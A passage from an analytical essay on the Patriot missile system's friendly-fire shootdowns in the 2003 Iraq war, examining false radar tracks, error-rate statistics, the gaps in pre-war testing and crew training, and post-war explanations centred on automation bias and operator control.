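In Postol's account, such a ghost can look like a missile only if two similar radars are working in the same mode and illuminating the same aircraft. He estimated the batteries' positions from a slide in a 32nd Command briefing and found that the areas in which their radars could detect aircraft at 15,000 and 30,000 feet overlapped. In his worked example, an aircraft flying at airliner speed produces a ghost whose height, speed and rate of descent match those of an Al Samoud or Al Fatah, two of Iraq's short-range missiles.

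Some of Riggs's observations fit this explanation. Soldiers first saw the ghosts in Kuwait, where the Army had packed many Patriot radars into a small area under heavy air traffic. A trainer using a single battery's simulation software might well not reproduce an effect that needed a second live radar. But soldiers would have seen the same pattern if the interference had come from radios, jammers or other radars, since Kuwait was crowded with those too. Postol's case rests on geometry and estimated positions rather than recorded signals.

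If Postol's explanation is right, each ghost should lie on the same bearing as a real aircraft, some distance behind it, and should vanish when the neighbouring battery switches off its radar or changes mode. Neither Postol nor Riggs mentions anyone testing this in Kuwait. A crew that knew about this pattern could also have used the shared bearing as a sign that a track might be false, at least when the display was not too crowded to show it.

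Pike offered a looser explanation. He thought that each radar was reporting a separate track and that the volume of data confused the computer, and he compared the system to "a haunted house" with many ghosts instead of one. In that case, the system would have failed to combine reports of one object, whereas Postol describes a false echo. Pike gave no technical evidence for his explanation.

None of these explanations fully accounts for real aircraft that the computer labelled as missiles. For the Tornado, the RAF Board blamed broad classification criteria and the missing IFF reply. Postol at first also assumed that the battery had misread the Tornado itself, and he thought the error should have been obvious. He told The Register that the only anti-radiation missile in the theatre was the American HARM, which flies at about Mach 2. A HARM would cover 120,000 to 140,000 feet in the minute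 the crew had available. The Tornado, which by his estimate was flying at no more than about Mach 0.8, would cover well under half that distance.

By September 2004 he had changed his mind. Dawn's *Pentagon accused of cover up over downing of UK plane* (2004) reports that, based on the appendix to the American investigation, he thought the crew had fired at a false track, probably created by other Patriot units nearby, and that the interceptor had then homed in on one of the Tornados. The false track was heading for a troop encampment 15 kilometres to the north, not for the battery. The computer had put it in threat category 9, too low to be marked for engagement. A missile approaching the battery would have been in category 1.

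Postol's account contradicts the RAF Board, which found that the display showed a missile coming straight at the crew. The Board had witness statements and the aircraft's recorder, while Postol had data that the Board's published summary does not discuss. The public documents do not settle the disagreement. If the Board is right, the crew accepted the computer's mistake, but if Postol is right, the computer made a false track without proposing to shoot at it, and the crew added its own mistake.

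### Eleven engagements, 41,000 sorties or millions of sightings

The rate of friendly-fire shootdowns looks very high or very low depending on the denominator. The Army's air defence commander at Fort Bliss asked for Hawley's study because two of the eleven American engagements had hit friendly aircraft, an 18% rate that he considered unacceptable.

Eleven engagements are too few to estimate the error rate precisely. If each had the same independent chance of being wrong, the exact 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 2% to 52%. This range is probably too narrow, because the engagements were not independent. The batteries had similar software and training, so a weakness that caused one error could easily cause another.

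The count is uncertain because Hawley's tally does not account for the interceptor that, according to the logs, was fired at a spurious track. The battery may have belonged to a coalition partner, or the tally may have excluded the launch. If the battery was American, three of twelve engagements (25%) were wrong. CBS News also reports twelve engagements, three of them involving American or allied planes, but its third plane is the F-16 that fired on a Patriot battery before the battery had launched anything.

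Missiles fired at false tracks are easily left out of the record because they leave no wreckage, and they can even be mistaken for successes. On 18 January 1991, an Army battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia was credited with the first interception of a Scud. According to the U.S. Department of Defense account, most reports did not identify that day's launches as reactions to false targets until after the war. The same mistake is less likely among the nine interceptions of 2003. The Defense Science Board found that enough other sensors had observed eight of them to call them successes, and it judged the ninth a probable success.

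The 18% figure also depends on how many missiles Iraq fired at places that Patriot was defending. If Iraq had fired ninety such missiles and the crews had engaged them all, the same two errors would have been about 2% of engagements. If it had fired none, they would have been 100%. The crews' ability to recognise a friendly aircraft would have been the same in both cases. The figure is the share of engagements that were wrong, so it excludes every false track that a crew rejected without firing.

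Dividing by sorties avoids this problem. Two losses in some 41,000 coalition sorties is one in 20,500, or about 0.005%. The small number of losses again leaves a wide range of possible rates, from about one in 5,700 to one in 170,000 if the losses were independent. But the risk varied between sorties. An aircraft that never came within range of a Patriot radar was in no danger from it, while one returning to a base in Kuwait might pass several batteries on every trip.

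The Defense Science Board was referring to this repeated exposure when it wrote of possible observations "in the millions". It does not show a calculation, but if each of its 60 fire units saw each of the 41,000 sorties once, the total would be about 2.5 million. The U.S. Army's count of 54 batteries would give about 2.2 million. No battery can have seen every aircraft, because the Army's count covers batteries in eight countries, but a battery could pick up the same aircraft more than once on a flight. With either total, two losses come to less than one per million observations.

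Patriot looks extremely safe by this measure but intolerable by Hawley's. The board did not conclude that the system was safe enough.

The board also put the battlefield ratio of friendly to enemy at 4,000 to 1. It compared the 41,000 sorties with the nine ballistic missiles that Patriot engaged, and the unrounded ratio is about 4,600 to 1. Iraq fired more than nine missiles, though the counts vary. Boese's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports Central Command's early figures of nine missiles engaged and six left alone because of where they were predicted to land. The 32nd Command later counted at least 23 ballistic and cruise missiles. Using 23 would reduce the ratio to about 1,800 to 1.

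At any of these ratios, a missile symbol is less reliable than a crew might assume. If the computer mislabelled only one sortie in 4,600 as a missile, it would have produced about nine false missile symbols in the war, as many as the real missiles that Patriot engaged. Only half of the missile symbols would have been correct, even though the computer had classified more than 99.9% of sorties correctly. A crew trained mainly on simulated missile attacks, where most missile symbols are real, would have had little reason to expect this.

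### The same losses from very different crews

The number of wrong engagements depends on three things: how often friendly aircraft were exposed to Patriot, how often the machine proposed one as a target, and how often the crew refused. A false nomination is a wrong track that the machine presents to the crew as a target to engage. The relationship is:

**expected wrong engagements = friendly exposures × false-nomination rate × (1 − rejection rate)**

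The nomination rate has to use the same unit as the exposures. With 41,000 sorties as the exposures, each of these invented combinations produces about two losses:

| False nominations per sortie | False nominations in the war | Share the crews reject | Expected losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20,500 | 2 | 0% | 2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 95% | 2.05 |
| 1 in 100 | 410 | 99.5% | 2.05 |

We cannot tell from the loss count alone how well the crews performed, because losses also depend on how often the machine made false nominations. If it made one per 1,000 sorties and crews rejected 95% of them, one in twenty got through. If it made one per 100 sorties, crews could have missed only one in 200 for the losses to be the same. In the top row, the machine errs only twice and the crews catch neither error.

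Chance makes the count even less informative. If the expected number of losses was two and the errors were independent, the same crews with the same equipment would have no losses in about one in seven such wars, and four or more about as often.

Other evidence counts against the top row. If the reports about Alpha Battery and Echo Battery are true, crews did reject some wrong tracks, and the machine must have proposed more than two. Riggs's "hundreds" is of the same order as the 410 false nominations in the bottom row, but it cannot be put into the formula as it stands. It includes tracks from before the invasion, and it may include many that the computer corrected before anyone had to decide.

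The formula treats each wrong engagement as the loss of an aircraft, but a missile fired at a ghost usually hits nothing, as seems to have happened in the logged launch before the Tornado shootdown. It also assumes that the machine always proposes the target, which would not be true of the Tornado shootdown if Postol's later reading is correct. Finally, it uses a single rejection rate for very different situations. Alpha had time to examine the flight data, while the crew in the logged launch could not override the system before it fired.

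A high rejection rate does not by itself show that a crew is good, because a crew that refused every target would reject every false nomination but also let every real missile through. The nine successful interceptions show that the Patriot force did not do this. They are weaker evidence about human judgement, because crews handled ballistic missiles in automatic mode, where a real missile needed no decision from them.

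To calculate how often crews rejected false tracks in the war, an analyst would need to know which tracks the system labeled hostile, what the crew did about each one, and what each object turned out to be. Working data recorders could have supplied the first two. Without that data, the best substitute for the battalion that Riggs visited may be the officer's daily reports on false tracks, but Riggs does not say how many tracks they recorded or what the crews did about them.

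## What tests and training before the war measured

Before the Army fielded Patriot's major upgrades, it held operational tests with ordinary soldiers at the consoles. Because testers choose the targets, they know which tracks are wrong and can record how the crew responds to each one, information that the combat record lacks.

After the war, an Army manager responsible for Patriot asked how specialists could have studied the system's human side for more than 20 years and missed the problems that the war exposed. Hawley and his colleagues reviewed the available test reports and human-factors assessments, starting with those from the mid-1980s. Hawley answered in 2007 that a series of operational tests had shown the software misclassifying tracks. The programme assumed that operators would compensate, but this was "never verified empirically during testing".

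### False targets in 1991

Patriot crews had encountered false targets twelve years before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 18 January 1991, two days before Iraq's first ballistic missile attack on coalition forces around Kuwait, Patriot batteries in Saudi Arabia began reacting to missiles that did not exist. The US Department of Defense later counted 20 such detections. According to one report, the batteries fired 22 missiles at them, while an official gave the number as 24.

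Stray radio signals from radar aircraft, jamming pods on fighters, airport radars, test equipment and communications sets leaked into the open back of the Patriot radar, and flawed software processed them as targets. The Army changed the software and hung makeshift shrouds behind the radars. In the first days, the computer directed the batteries' responses and soldiers had no part in the decision to shoot. Units later switched to a manual mode in which operators decided whether to fire.

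The Department found no evidence that Patriots engaged a false target after 23 January and presumed that the repairs to the equipment and software were the reason. This may well be right, but the switch to manual firing makes it hard to be sure, because operators may have rejected any false targets that still appeared, and nobody seems to have recorded whether any did.

The number of launches doesn't show how often soldiers rejected false targets either. If batteries fired two missiles per target, 22 missiles would mean that they engaged eleven of the 20 false targets and left nine alone. But the computer was making that choice early in the war, so this ratio would be a poor measure of the soldiers' judgment.

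In 1991, Patriot sometimes reported missiles that were not there, and units took the decision to fire away from the computer. The Army could have drawn a lesson from this, but Hawley writes that the lesson that prevailed was that automatic fire had beaten the Scud. Patriot's "seeming success" emboldened its users, who went along with the developers' lack of urgency about classification errors.

Patriot crews did not fire on any allied aircraft in the 1991 Gulf War. The news agency UPI (2003) attributed this to "weapons hold", the strictest of the three control statuses. It suggested that an exercise three years earlier had given the Army good reason for caution.

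### Friendly aircraft in exercises

*Joint Engagement Zone (JEZ)* (Grosvenor, 1991), a study by a US Air Force major, cites two of the Air Force's Green Flag training exercises, from 1988 and 1989. In both, friendly fire increased when ground-based missile units and friendly fighters shared the same airspace. Grosvenor gave no rates because he wanted to keep the study unclassified.

UPI reported rates for the 1988 exercise from a master's thesis by Jeffrey Chlebowski, a retired Marine major. With IFF and radio both jammed, Patriot batteries "fired on" friendly jets that strayed into missile zones 50% of the time. When the organisers restored IFF, the rate fell to 6%.

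These percentages are the closest thing to a pre-war score in the public record, although they are second-hand and UPI does not say how many aircraft were involved. They measure how often batteries engaged friendly aircraft, which depends on both the machine's errors and the crew's. If crews fired only at aircraft that the machine proposed as targets, they rejected at most half of its proposals while IFF was jammed. They would have rejected half if the machine proposed every stray aircraft, because the engagement rate was 50%, and a smaller share, possibly none, if it proposed fewer.

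By the same reasoning, the rejection rate with IFF working could be anywhere from zero to 94%. A valid IFF reply would have removed most friendly aircraft from the queue before anyone had to judge them, so both excellent crews and crews who rejected nothing could have produced a 6% friendly-fire rate.

Friendly aircraft in this exercise therefore relied mainly on an electronic reply for protection, and other exercises showed that the reply was unreliable. After the war, the Defense Science Board pointed to those exercises and was "puzzled" that the fault had never attracted enough support for a lasting repair. Operators would most need to compensate for the machine when IFF failed, but in 1988 batteries engaged half the stray jets under that condition.

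The Pentagon responded to the Green Flag results by chartering a joint test of the "joint engagement zone", in which fighters and missile units would fight in the same airspace. Grosvenor expected the idea to work if new sensors could recognise an aircraft without a reply from it. UPI reports that when the military tried mixing aircraft and missile units in August 1993, the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, found "unacceptably high levels of (simulated) fratricide". CBS News quotes a 1996 Pentagon report on "very high 'fratricide' levels" in the early 1990s, which may refer to the same trial.

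Similar errors continued until shortly before the war. The military confirmed to CBS News that Patriots with simulated missiles had friendly-fire problems in exercises in 1997, 2000 and 2002. In one case they would have destroyed a formation of four F-16s. A military spokesperson told Boese that the system targeted friendly aircraft twice in a field evaluation in March 2000 and carried out unintended simulated engagements of friendly forces in April 2002, eleven months before the invasion.

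Philip Coyle, the Pentagon's test director from 1994 to 2001, told CBS News that in some Patriot tests soldiers had operated the system while pilots flew real aircraft past it. He said the soldiers would have shot down friendly planes if they had been using live missiles.

None of these accounts describes the crews' decisions. Two wrong engagements in March 2000 could have come from five false nominations or five hundred. The accounts also don't specify what kind of mistake the system made. Patriot might have classified a friendly aircraft as hostile, the obvious danger in an exercise about shared airspace, or it might have classified an aircraft as a missile, as it did in 2003. A crew could be much better at catching one of these errors than the other.

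### What Army testers planned to score

The Army could observe the crews better in its own operational tests. The U.S. Army Operational Test and Evaluation Command's *Test and Evaluation Plan* (1996) describes one of these tests, for the PAC-3 upgrades, in detail. PAC-3 referred to both an upgrade programme and its new interceptor, and the Army introduced the upgrades in three stages, called configurations. The test of the second configuration took place at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico and at nearby Fort Bliss in May and June 1996.

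Soldiers from a reduced battalion were to run the equipment in three settings. They would use real Patriot equipment against artificial targets in a simulator, track live aircraft in the field without firing, and finally fire two missiles at two targets. In the simulator, at least, the testers could in principle have mixed false tracks with real ones and counted how many of the false ones the crews rejected, but they planned to count other things.

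| What the testers planned to score | What the score could show about wrong targets |
|---|---|
| Share of targets correctly classified, and correctly identified as friend, hostile or unknown | How often the labels were wrong, but not whether a crew caught the mistake |
| Share of anti-radiation missiles correctly classified | How many real missiles the system missed, but not how many aircraft it labelled as missiles |
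| Probability of a successful launch decision | Whether the system went on to fire at a target it was supposed to destroy |
| Share of targets intercepted | Nothing |
| Operators' efficiency at critical tasks | An observer's judgement, if refusing a target was among the tasks |
| Share of engagements that were erroneous | How often crew and machine together fired at the wrong thing |

The last measure, the percentage of engagements that were erroneous, came closest to what the Army needed to know. The requirements for PAC-3 set a classified maximum for it. But the testers left it out of the 1996 test and postponed it until a later one, when new software for classifying and identifying targets would be ready.

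Waiting made some sense because the new software was meant to improve identification, but the Army kept fielding what it had in the meantime. DOT&E's *FY98 Annual Report*, from the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing, lists the second configuration as already in the field. That configuration included new software for recognising anti-radiation missiles from their flight profiles, the kind of judgement that went wrong in the Tornado shootdown. The Army had put this function into service before the operational test in which it planned to count erroneous engagements, though the battery that shot down the Tornado may have had a later version by 2003.

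DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, completed a report on PAC-3's operational and live-fire testing in October 2002, according to a list it published. If the Army had counted erroneous engagements by then, the result should be in that report. Neither Hawley's review nor the Defense Science Board's public summary cites such a result. Even a good result would not have shown how much was due to the crews and how much to the machine.

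Public information about the later tests mostly covered whether missiles hit. The Los Angeles Times reported that in four operational tests, two of seven PAC-3 interceptors destroyed their targets, one struck a glancing blow, and four missed or failed to launch. Two of three older missiles hit, both against drone aircraft.

Test results like these shaped commanders' opinions of the system. Shortly before the invasion, Brigadier General Howard Bromberg told Riggs at the headquarters of the 32nd Army Air and Missile Defense Command that he was "very comfortable" with the system, partly because he had been involved in testing it and there had been "numerous test shots" before the Army decided to field it. A test shot can show that an interceptor hits its target, but not that a crew can choose the right target, because the target is chosen before the test begins.

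The harder scenarios that testers wanted also focused on missiles. In 1998 the Pentagon office was pressing the Army to add simulated threats to its live firings, so that a battery would face many incoming missiles at once. That would have been a hard test of missile defense, but in Iraq there were many friendly aircraft in the sky and only a few missiles.

Money and time probably limited what the Army could test. The PAC-3 programme combined the aims of its engineering and operational tests where it could, to keep testing to a minimum. In his report for 2002, the head of DOT&E warned that pressure on cost and schedule in weapons programmes in general was producing a practice in which "learning about performance is avoided".

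### How assessors treated soldiers' performance

The Army had a programme called MANPRINT (manpower and personnel integration) to make sure that soldiers could use its equipment. In the 1996 test, MANPRINT was an "additional" issue, while mission performance, survivability and reliability were "critical" ones.

The MANPRINT question was whether qualified soldiers, with the training they had received, could perform their tasks to standard under operational conditions. The testers planned to answer it largely with observers' judgements, surveys and questionnaires. They would consider the issue met if neither health and safety nor the design of the equipment for human use had got worse. The operators' proficiency was only supporting evidence, so a crew could in principle have handled false tracks badly without changing the verdict.

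Hawley found much the same approach throughout the earlier assessments. They focused on what he calls "1472 issues", after MIL-STD-1472, the military's design standard for controls, displays and symbols. Operators need symbols they can read, but a display could meet every clause of the standard and still misidentify an aircraft. On the night of the Tornado shootdown, the crew correctly read a symbol that wrongly showed a friendly aircraft as a missile.

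Questionnaires could miss mistakes that operators didn't notice. Assessors relied heavily on "user juries", panels of experienced people who gave their opinions of the system, but Hawley points out that operators who are new to a system's functions often "don't know what they don't know". If an operator accepts a false track in a simulator, sees the symbol disappear after a simulated launch and hears no more about it, they have good reason to report that things went well. To find the mistake, a tester would have to compare the operator's decision with what was actually there.

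Test organisers also classed soldier performance as a supportability matter rather than as part of system performance. Hawley thinks this encouraged testers to focus on hardware and software and treat the operators' effect on the results as secondary.

When human errors turned up in the results, people on the programme commonly dismissed them as isolated training issues to fix later. Hawley says that most of the problems labelled this way were never fixed. Equipment faults got more attention. UPI reports that an operational test in 1999 found that the radar's failure rate was 2.4 times greater than expected, and that later testing brought the problem under control. Army rules required programme managers to produce a "get well" plan for such faults before a system was released. During a test after the war, the Army's independent evaluator concluded that it had no authority to demand such a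 plan from the commands responsible for training.

Hawley writes that many of the human problems seen in Iraq "were starting to show up in earlier test results", but also that the assessments and test reports never discussed inadequate training or the operators' weakening control over the system. Most likely, testers recorded individual errors without recognising a general problem. If an operator missed something on the display, it would have been reported as a single training issue. Nobody considered those errors together and asked whether a crew supervising a largely automatic system could still tell when it was wrong.

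Assessors could have learned to ask this from other fields. Researchers had written at length about the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 1988 shootdown of an Iranian airliner by the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser. In both cases, people had to make sense of a complicated automated system under pressure. Hawley found no mention of either event in Patriot's MANPRINT documents.

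His criticism is more credible because he includes himself in it. He writes of what "we as a community" missed, and says that the contractor, the Army's developers and its testers also missed it or played it down. But he quotes few of the old reports directly, so outsiders have to trust his summary. The 1996 plan is an independent check on part of that summary, and matches it on the questionnaires, the design standard and the low rank given to soldiers' performance.

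### Drills, speed and trust

The lessons-learned briefing that Government Executive obtained in 2003 acknowledged that for twelve years the officers at Patriot consoles had trained mainly on ballistic missiles, the threat the Army expected them to face. It said that some of the skills they needed to keep track of friendly and enemy aircraft had "atrophied" as a result.

According to the Ministry of Defence summary of the RAF Board of Inquiry's findings, Patriot crews learned in training to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The training focused on generic threats rather than on identifying false alarms. Hawley describes the branch's culture in nearly the same words, adding that crews were to trust the system "without question". The British and American investigators shared information, so the two accounts may not be independent.

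The Army's board of inquiry criticised the training for emphasising "rote drills versus the exercise of high-level judgment". Hawley explains that units practised the air battle much as they practised setting up their equipment or packing it for a move, by repeating a routine until it was fast. This works for setting up a launcher, where the correct steps are much the same each time, but it is a poor way to learn to recognise a wrong track, because the crew has to notice that the usual steps do not fit.

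Evaluations of individuals and units checked whether crews performed routine drills satisfactorily. Crews that did, and their commanders, came to believe the crews were ready for combat. The Army board thought Patriot "too lethal" to give to people "trained to such a limited standard". The branch also tended to put inexperienced soldiers in key positions at the battery and in the battalion's control centre.

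Soldiers in Kuwait had learned the emphasis on speed. Specialist Terrence Barnes, an operator in Echo Battery, told Riggs, "You've got to be able to react fast." Lieutenant James Chase, who sat beside him, spoke of thinking quickly, staying calm and making the right decision. Neither man took part in the later shootdown. They were right about the job, because a crew that hesitated over a real short-range missile might have had no time left to stop it.

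UPI describes a paper, given at a 1995 workshop at White Sands, on how waiting before firing at aircraft affected friendly fire in simulated air battles where IFF had failed. While within range of a Patriot battery, friendly aircraft strayed from their expected paths for 30 to 79 seconds, but every hostile aircraft was off those paths for at least 90. Waiting 60 seconds before firing reduced the likelihood of friendly fire by 86% and let no additional hostile aircraft through.

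This rule would have been hard to apply in 2003 because it works for tracks that the crew believes are aircraft. Once the computer has labeled a track a missile, waiting a minute looks reckless, and a crew that trusts the label has no reason to use a procedure for aircraft. Crews would have needed training in how to doubt the label before they could benefit from the 1995 result.

Hawley found that information about the known classification problems had not reached operator training or unit procedures. The programme relied on operators to correct these errors, but the Army let its crews go on believing that the system would not confuse an aircraft with an anti-radiation or ballistic missile.

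False missile tracks began to appear on screens in Kuwait when it was already late to start teaching crews about them, and Raytheon's trainer could not reproduce the tracks for practice. Soldiers tried to work out for themselves how to distinguish a false track from a real missile. Because units could not create false tracks on demand, they could not practise holding fire on them or find out how often their crews would do so. The Army's simulator at White Sands may have been more capable than the trainer's equipment, but crews waiting to invade Iraq could not use it.

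### Did testing overstate the crews?

No public document from before the war contains a score for how well Patriot crews rejected false or misclassified tracks, so there is no basis for saying that testing overstated how well they would perform. The closest measures are the unit evaluations, which may have been accurate about drills. Commanders were wrong to treat a good drill score as proof that a crew could judge a doubtful target.

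Some operational tests may have made the crews look better than they were. Hawley describes test planners who restrict or script events to work around soldiers who are not ready, which would hide their weaknesses. He saw much of this in a test after the war, but does not report it for any particular test before 2003. Poor preparation can also worsen results. In a 1990 review of operational tests, Hawley and a colleague found that badly prepared soldiers were among the most common reasons tests failed, usually because nobody could tell whether the equipment or its users had caused a poor result.

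The documents give much better support to a different criticism, that the Army never measured this skill at all. Hawley says so directly, and the 1996 plan shows how even a large, carefully organised test with real soldiers could leave it unmeasured. The case is incomplete because Hawley may not have had every report, and a classified test could have counted wrong engagements without the result becoming public. But if any test did produce a rejection rate, it is odd that the Army's own researcher missed it while looking for that kind of evidence.

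Coyle and Joseph Cirincione, who led a congressional investigation of Patriot after the 1991 war, charge that tests had exposed the danger to friendly aircraft and that the programme put off dealing with it. Coyle told CBS News he believed the people running Patriot knew about the misidentifications but gave priority to hitting targets. The record from 1988 to 2002 largely supports their charge on the machine's errors and on friendly fire in general.

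The military did some work on the problem in those years. The Pentagon chartered a joint test, the Army set a limit on erroneous engagements and paid for better identification software, and a Pentagon council told the services to improve their IFF procedures. These efforts addressed the equipment and the rules for using it, but none tested whether a crew would notice when the equipment was wrong.

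Soldiers were operating Patriot in the tests that Coyle described, and friendly aircraft would still have been shot down. Whatever corrections the operators made were not enough. The Army therefore already had evidence against the assumption that operators would compensate for the system's errors in Iraq, and had reason to check it.

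## How the Defense Science Board and Army researchers explained the failures

After the war, two American groups examined the broader question of why Patriot had been liable to fire on friendly aircraft. A Defense Science Board task force studied the whole system, while a small team under Hawley at the Army Research Laboratory studied its operators. In 2013, McCarthy applied a method from safety engineering to the Tornado shootdown. All three looked for causes outside the crew's shelter, but they emphasized different ones.

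### The task force and its evidence

SpaceNews reports that Michael Wynne, the Pentagon's acting head of acquisition, commissioned the board's study in June 2003. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2003), the task force was to assess doctrine, training and personnel management as well as equipment, and to find lessons for the Medium Extended Air Defense System (MEADS), Patriot's planned successor. The task force worked from August 2003 to June 2004 and held its meetings in private. Its full report is classified. The public summary, dated January 2005, has three pages of findings followed by lists of members and briefings.

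Michael Williams, a retired Marine general, and William Delaney of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory led the task force. The eight other members came from Lincoln Laboratory, defence companies and consultancies. Their government adviser, Michael Eison, worked in the Army office responsible for Patriot and other air and missile defence programmes. He gave five of the seven briefings at the first meeting, so the members first heard about Patriot's failures from that office.

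Other views came later from the Air Force, Central Command, Raytheon and the Center for Naval Analyses, a research organisation that works for the Navy. A meeting in February 2004 dealt mainly with IFF. Judging by the titles, operators got less attention. Of the 40 items on the briefing list, one mentions training and one mentions the software tabs on the crews' consoles. No briefing is listed from the RAF or the Army Research Laboratory, and none is described as a crew's own account.

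### Three shortfalls

The task force wrote that there was often "insufficient data to pin down the exact causes of failure". It therefore described weaknesses that had made such accidents more likely, without determining what each contributed to each loss.

The first problem was the poor performance of Mode 4 IFF, which had already shown up in exercises. The task force wanted the military to fix Mode 4 and add other protection, such as safe corridors for aircraft flying home. A corridor would help an aircraft whose transponder had failed in flight only if the batteries below knew where the corridor was and held their fire along it. The Tornado was flying at the published speeds and heights when a battery shot it down.

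The second shortfall was in shared awareness of the airspace. The task force found that the communication links, the means of matching tracks from different sensors and the overall design for sharing information were "simply not there", although people tended to assume that Patriot, the Air Force's AWACS radar aircraft and the Navy's Aegis ships passed data to one another and combined their tracks into one picture. Rules may also have limited data sharing. One of the task force's briefings covered a ban on moving data in and out of the theatre and limits in Pentagon regulations on matching tracks, but the public findings do not discuss these restrictions.

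Sharing data also spreads mistakes. On 2 April, the Patriot units compared what they saw, and their agreement made them more confident in a wrong conclusion. An AWACS aircraft or an Aegis ship could have given them a more independent check than a second Patriot battery, because it would have used a different kind of radar in a different place. Links between different systems are therefore more valuable than links among Patriot units.

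The third shortfall was Patriot's operating philosophy, procedures, displays and software, which the task force called "a poor match" to the conditions of the war. Largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, but Iraq fired only a few missiles, and the sky was full of friendly aircraft. A Raytheon spokesman told SpaceNews that the report confirmed the system had performed as designed. That may be true, but the task force was criticizing the design as unsuited to this war.

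### More control for the operator

In the summary, the task force recommended "more operator involvement and control", which would require new software, displays and training. Hawley published two more extracts from the recommendations, which he says are unclassified. In one, the task force wanted Patriot to move towards "more of a 'man-in-the-loop' philosophy", with operators aware of and in control of each engagement. In the other, it asked for training on "confusing and complex scenarios that contain unbriefed surprises".

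The request for surprises addressed a gap in training. A crew that expects a simulated attack can do well by following the drill quickly. If the instructor adds a false track to the attack without warning, the crew has to work out whether the drill applies.

The case for more operator control is weaker. Before the war, the Patriot programme assumed that operators would catch the computer's errors. The task force assumed they would do so if they had more control, but neither the summary nor the extracts include data on how well operators recognised wrong tracks. The task force did not publish a comparison of crews in automatic and semi-automatic mode, or an estimate of how many real missiles a more cautious crew might let through.

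That last figure matters because the task force expected harder wars than the one in Iraq, in which Patriot would fight aircraft and missiles at the same time. It wanted operators to have more control in those wars, but it also thought that heavy missile attacks called for automation. Philip Coyle, the former Pentagon test director, told SpaceNews that operators could probably have more control without slowing the decision much. This is plausible for slow targets, but the article gives no timings to support it.

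The public findings also do not rank the three shortfalls, assess the rules of engagement, or mention personnel management, even though the task force's mandate covered it.

### General Vane's question

The Army Research Laboratory's study began with an email from Major General Michael Vane, the commander at Fort Bliss. He asked how to establish vigilance at the right moment in a job he described as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". According to Hawley, Vane was worried about operators' "lack of vigilance", their poor grasp of what their displays showed, and their "absolute trust in automation".

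The official boards had already examined the incidents in detail. Vane wanted to know how the air defence branch had reached the point where such incidents were, in Hawley's words, "almost inevitable". Hawley's team spent the summer and autumn of 2004 reading documents from the boards of inquiry, interviewing knowledgeable people around Fort Bliss, and watching Patriot crews train and operate. They briefed Vane in October.

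The Defense Science Board's task force had finished its work by then, so it probably did not take its conclusions from Hawley's team. But both groups drew on the Army's investigations. Their agreement lends some support to their conclusions, though less than if they had started from separate evidence.

### From automation to automation bias

Hawley's team explained the shootdowns with a diagram of their causes. Hawley describes the diagram as broad and conceptual, and it does not follow the operators' actions step by step.

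The chain starts with "undisciplined automation", in which designers automate whatever the computer can handle and leave the rest to the operators, without considering how this will affect them. Hawley says Patriot's developers and testers paid little explicit attention to what the leftover tasks were, whether people could do them, how to train people for them, or how reliable the crew and machine would be together.

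The Patriot programme did not fully address the classification faults that tests had revealed, and it kept looking for technical fixes, such as artificial intelligence and sensors that could recognise an aircraft without a reply from it. The Army's board of inquiry also found a "fascination with and blind faith in technology". Training and procedures did not reflect the faults, so the crews had no particular reason to doubt the display.

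The next causes in the chain are drill-based training and the posting of inexperienced soldiers to key positions. In his later account, Hawley adds that the Army reduced both the experience of its crews and their training after the 1991 war. He wrote in Armed Forces Journal that research suggests it takes several years of full-time work just to become competent at such a job, and that the Army's personnel system rarely left anyone at a Patriot console for that long.

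The final cause was automation bias, which means unwarranted reliance on a machine's output. Hawley's team traced it to decisions that developers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier, and did not think the crews deserved much of the blame.

The chain is based on the theory of supervisory control, in which a person monitors an automated process and steps in when necessary. The engineer Thomas Sheridan developed the idea while thinking about spacecraft so far away that radio delays kept ground controllers from steering them directly. Patriot's operators also could not rely on direct control, because a ballistic missile might arrive before they could work through an engagement by hand.

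Hawley and colleagues reviewed research on why people find this role difficult. Even highly motivated people struggle to keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. People who rely on automated decisions can pay less attention to information that contradicts them. A more reliable machine can also do more harm when it fails, because its users have had less reason to check it.

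Designers automate a task because they expect a computer to do it better than a person, but then they ask a person to check the computer's work. To check it well, the operator needs to understand the task deeply, but no longer gets practice doing it. The researchers concluded that automation often increases the need for training.

### Does automation bias fit the two shootdowns?

Automation bias covers two mistakes. An operator may miss a problem because their attention has lapsed, or may consider the machine's answer and accept it too readily.

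Vane's email was about lapses of attention, but neither shootdown looks much like one. The crew that fired on the Tornado saw the missile symbol and queried its IFF. On 2 April, operators in several shelters were comparing reports of the track.

Accepting the computer's answer too readily describes the failure better, but it counts as bias only if the trust was unwarranted. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado saw a missile symbol, got no reply to its query and had no picture of the airspace from other units. The Army had also let its crews believe that the system would not confuse aircraft with missiles, so it was reasonable for the crew to believe the display, even though it was wrong. The fault lay more with those who knew about the errors and did not tell the crews.

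If the track followed a real aircraft, the F/A-18 shootdown gives the idea more support, because the aircraft's speed could have exposed the error.

The order to bring the launchers to ready was a different kind of mistake. If Hawley's account is right, the battalion's tactical director lost track of what the system was about to do. Hawley and colleagues treat this loss of situational awareness as a separate hazard of supervisory control. It can happen to someone who distrusts the computer and only wants more time to check.

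Automation bias therefore describes the Army's attitude to Patriot better than it explains either crew's thinking. Nobody has published a test of how these operators would have judged the same tracks without the computer's label.

### The paper from 1992

Hawley had made much of this argument before. While working on an air defence project at Fort Bliss in 1992, he became convinced that the Army would run into trouble if it kept using Patriot in automatic mode. He told system developers and training developers so and, by his own account, "got nowhere". He then wrote the first version of *The Human Side of Automation*, a working paper that applied existing research on automation to air defence. The Army Research Laboratory did not publish it until 2005.

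After the shootdowns, Hawley gave his old paper to the senior officer who had led the Army's inquiry. A few days later, Hawley saw a copy on the desk of a warrant officer who had been one of the inquiry's main technical specialists. The warrant officer asked whether Hawley had really written it in 1992 and told him that it "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in the war.

Hawley is the only source for this conversation, and the 2005 version discusses the 2003 war, so it cannot establish what he had predicted. But in a related report published before the war, *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense*, Hawley (1994) warned that operators who had handed tasks to a computer might be slow to notice an abnormal situation and take too long to decide what to do. He expected the harm from badly designed automation to be most apparent at critical, fast-moving moments.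 He also observed that military users tended to train for automated systems much as they had for manual ones.

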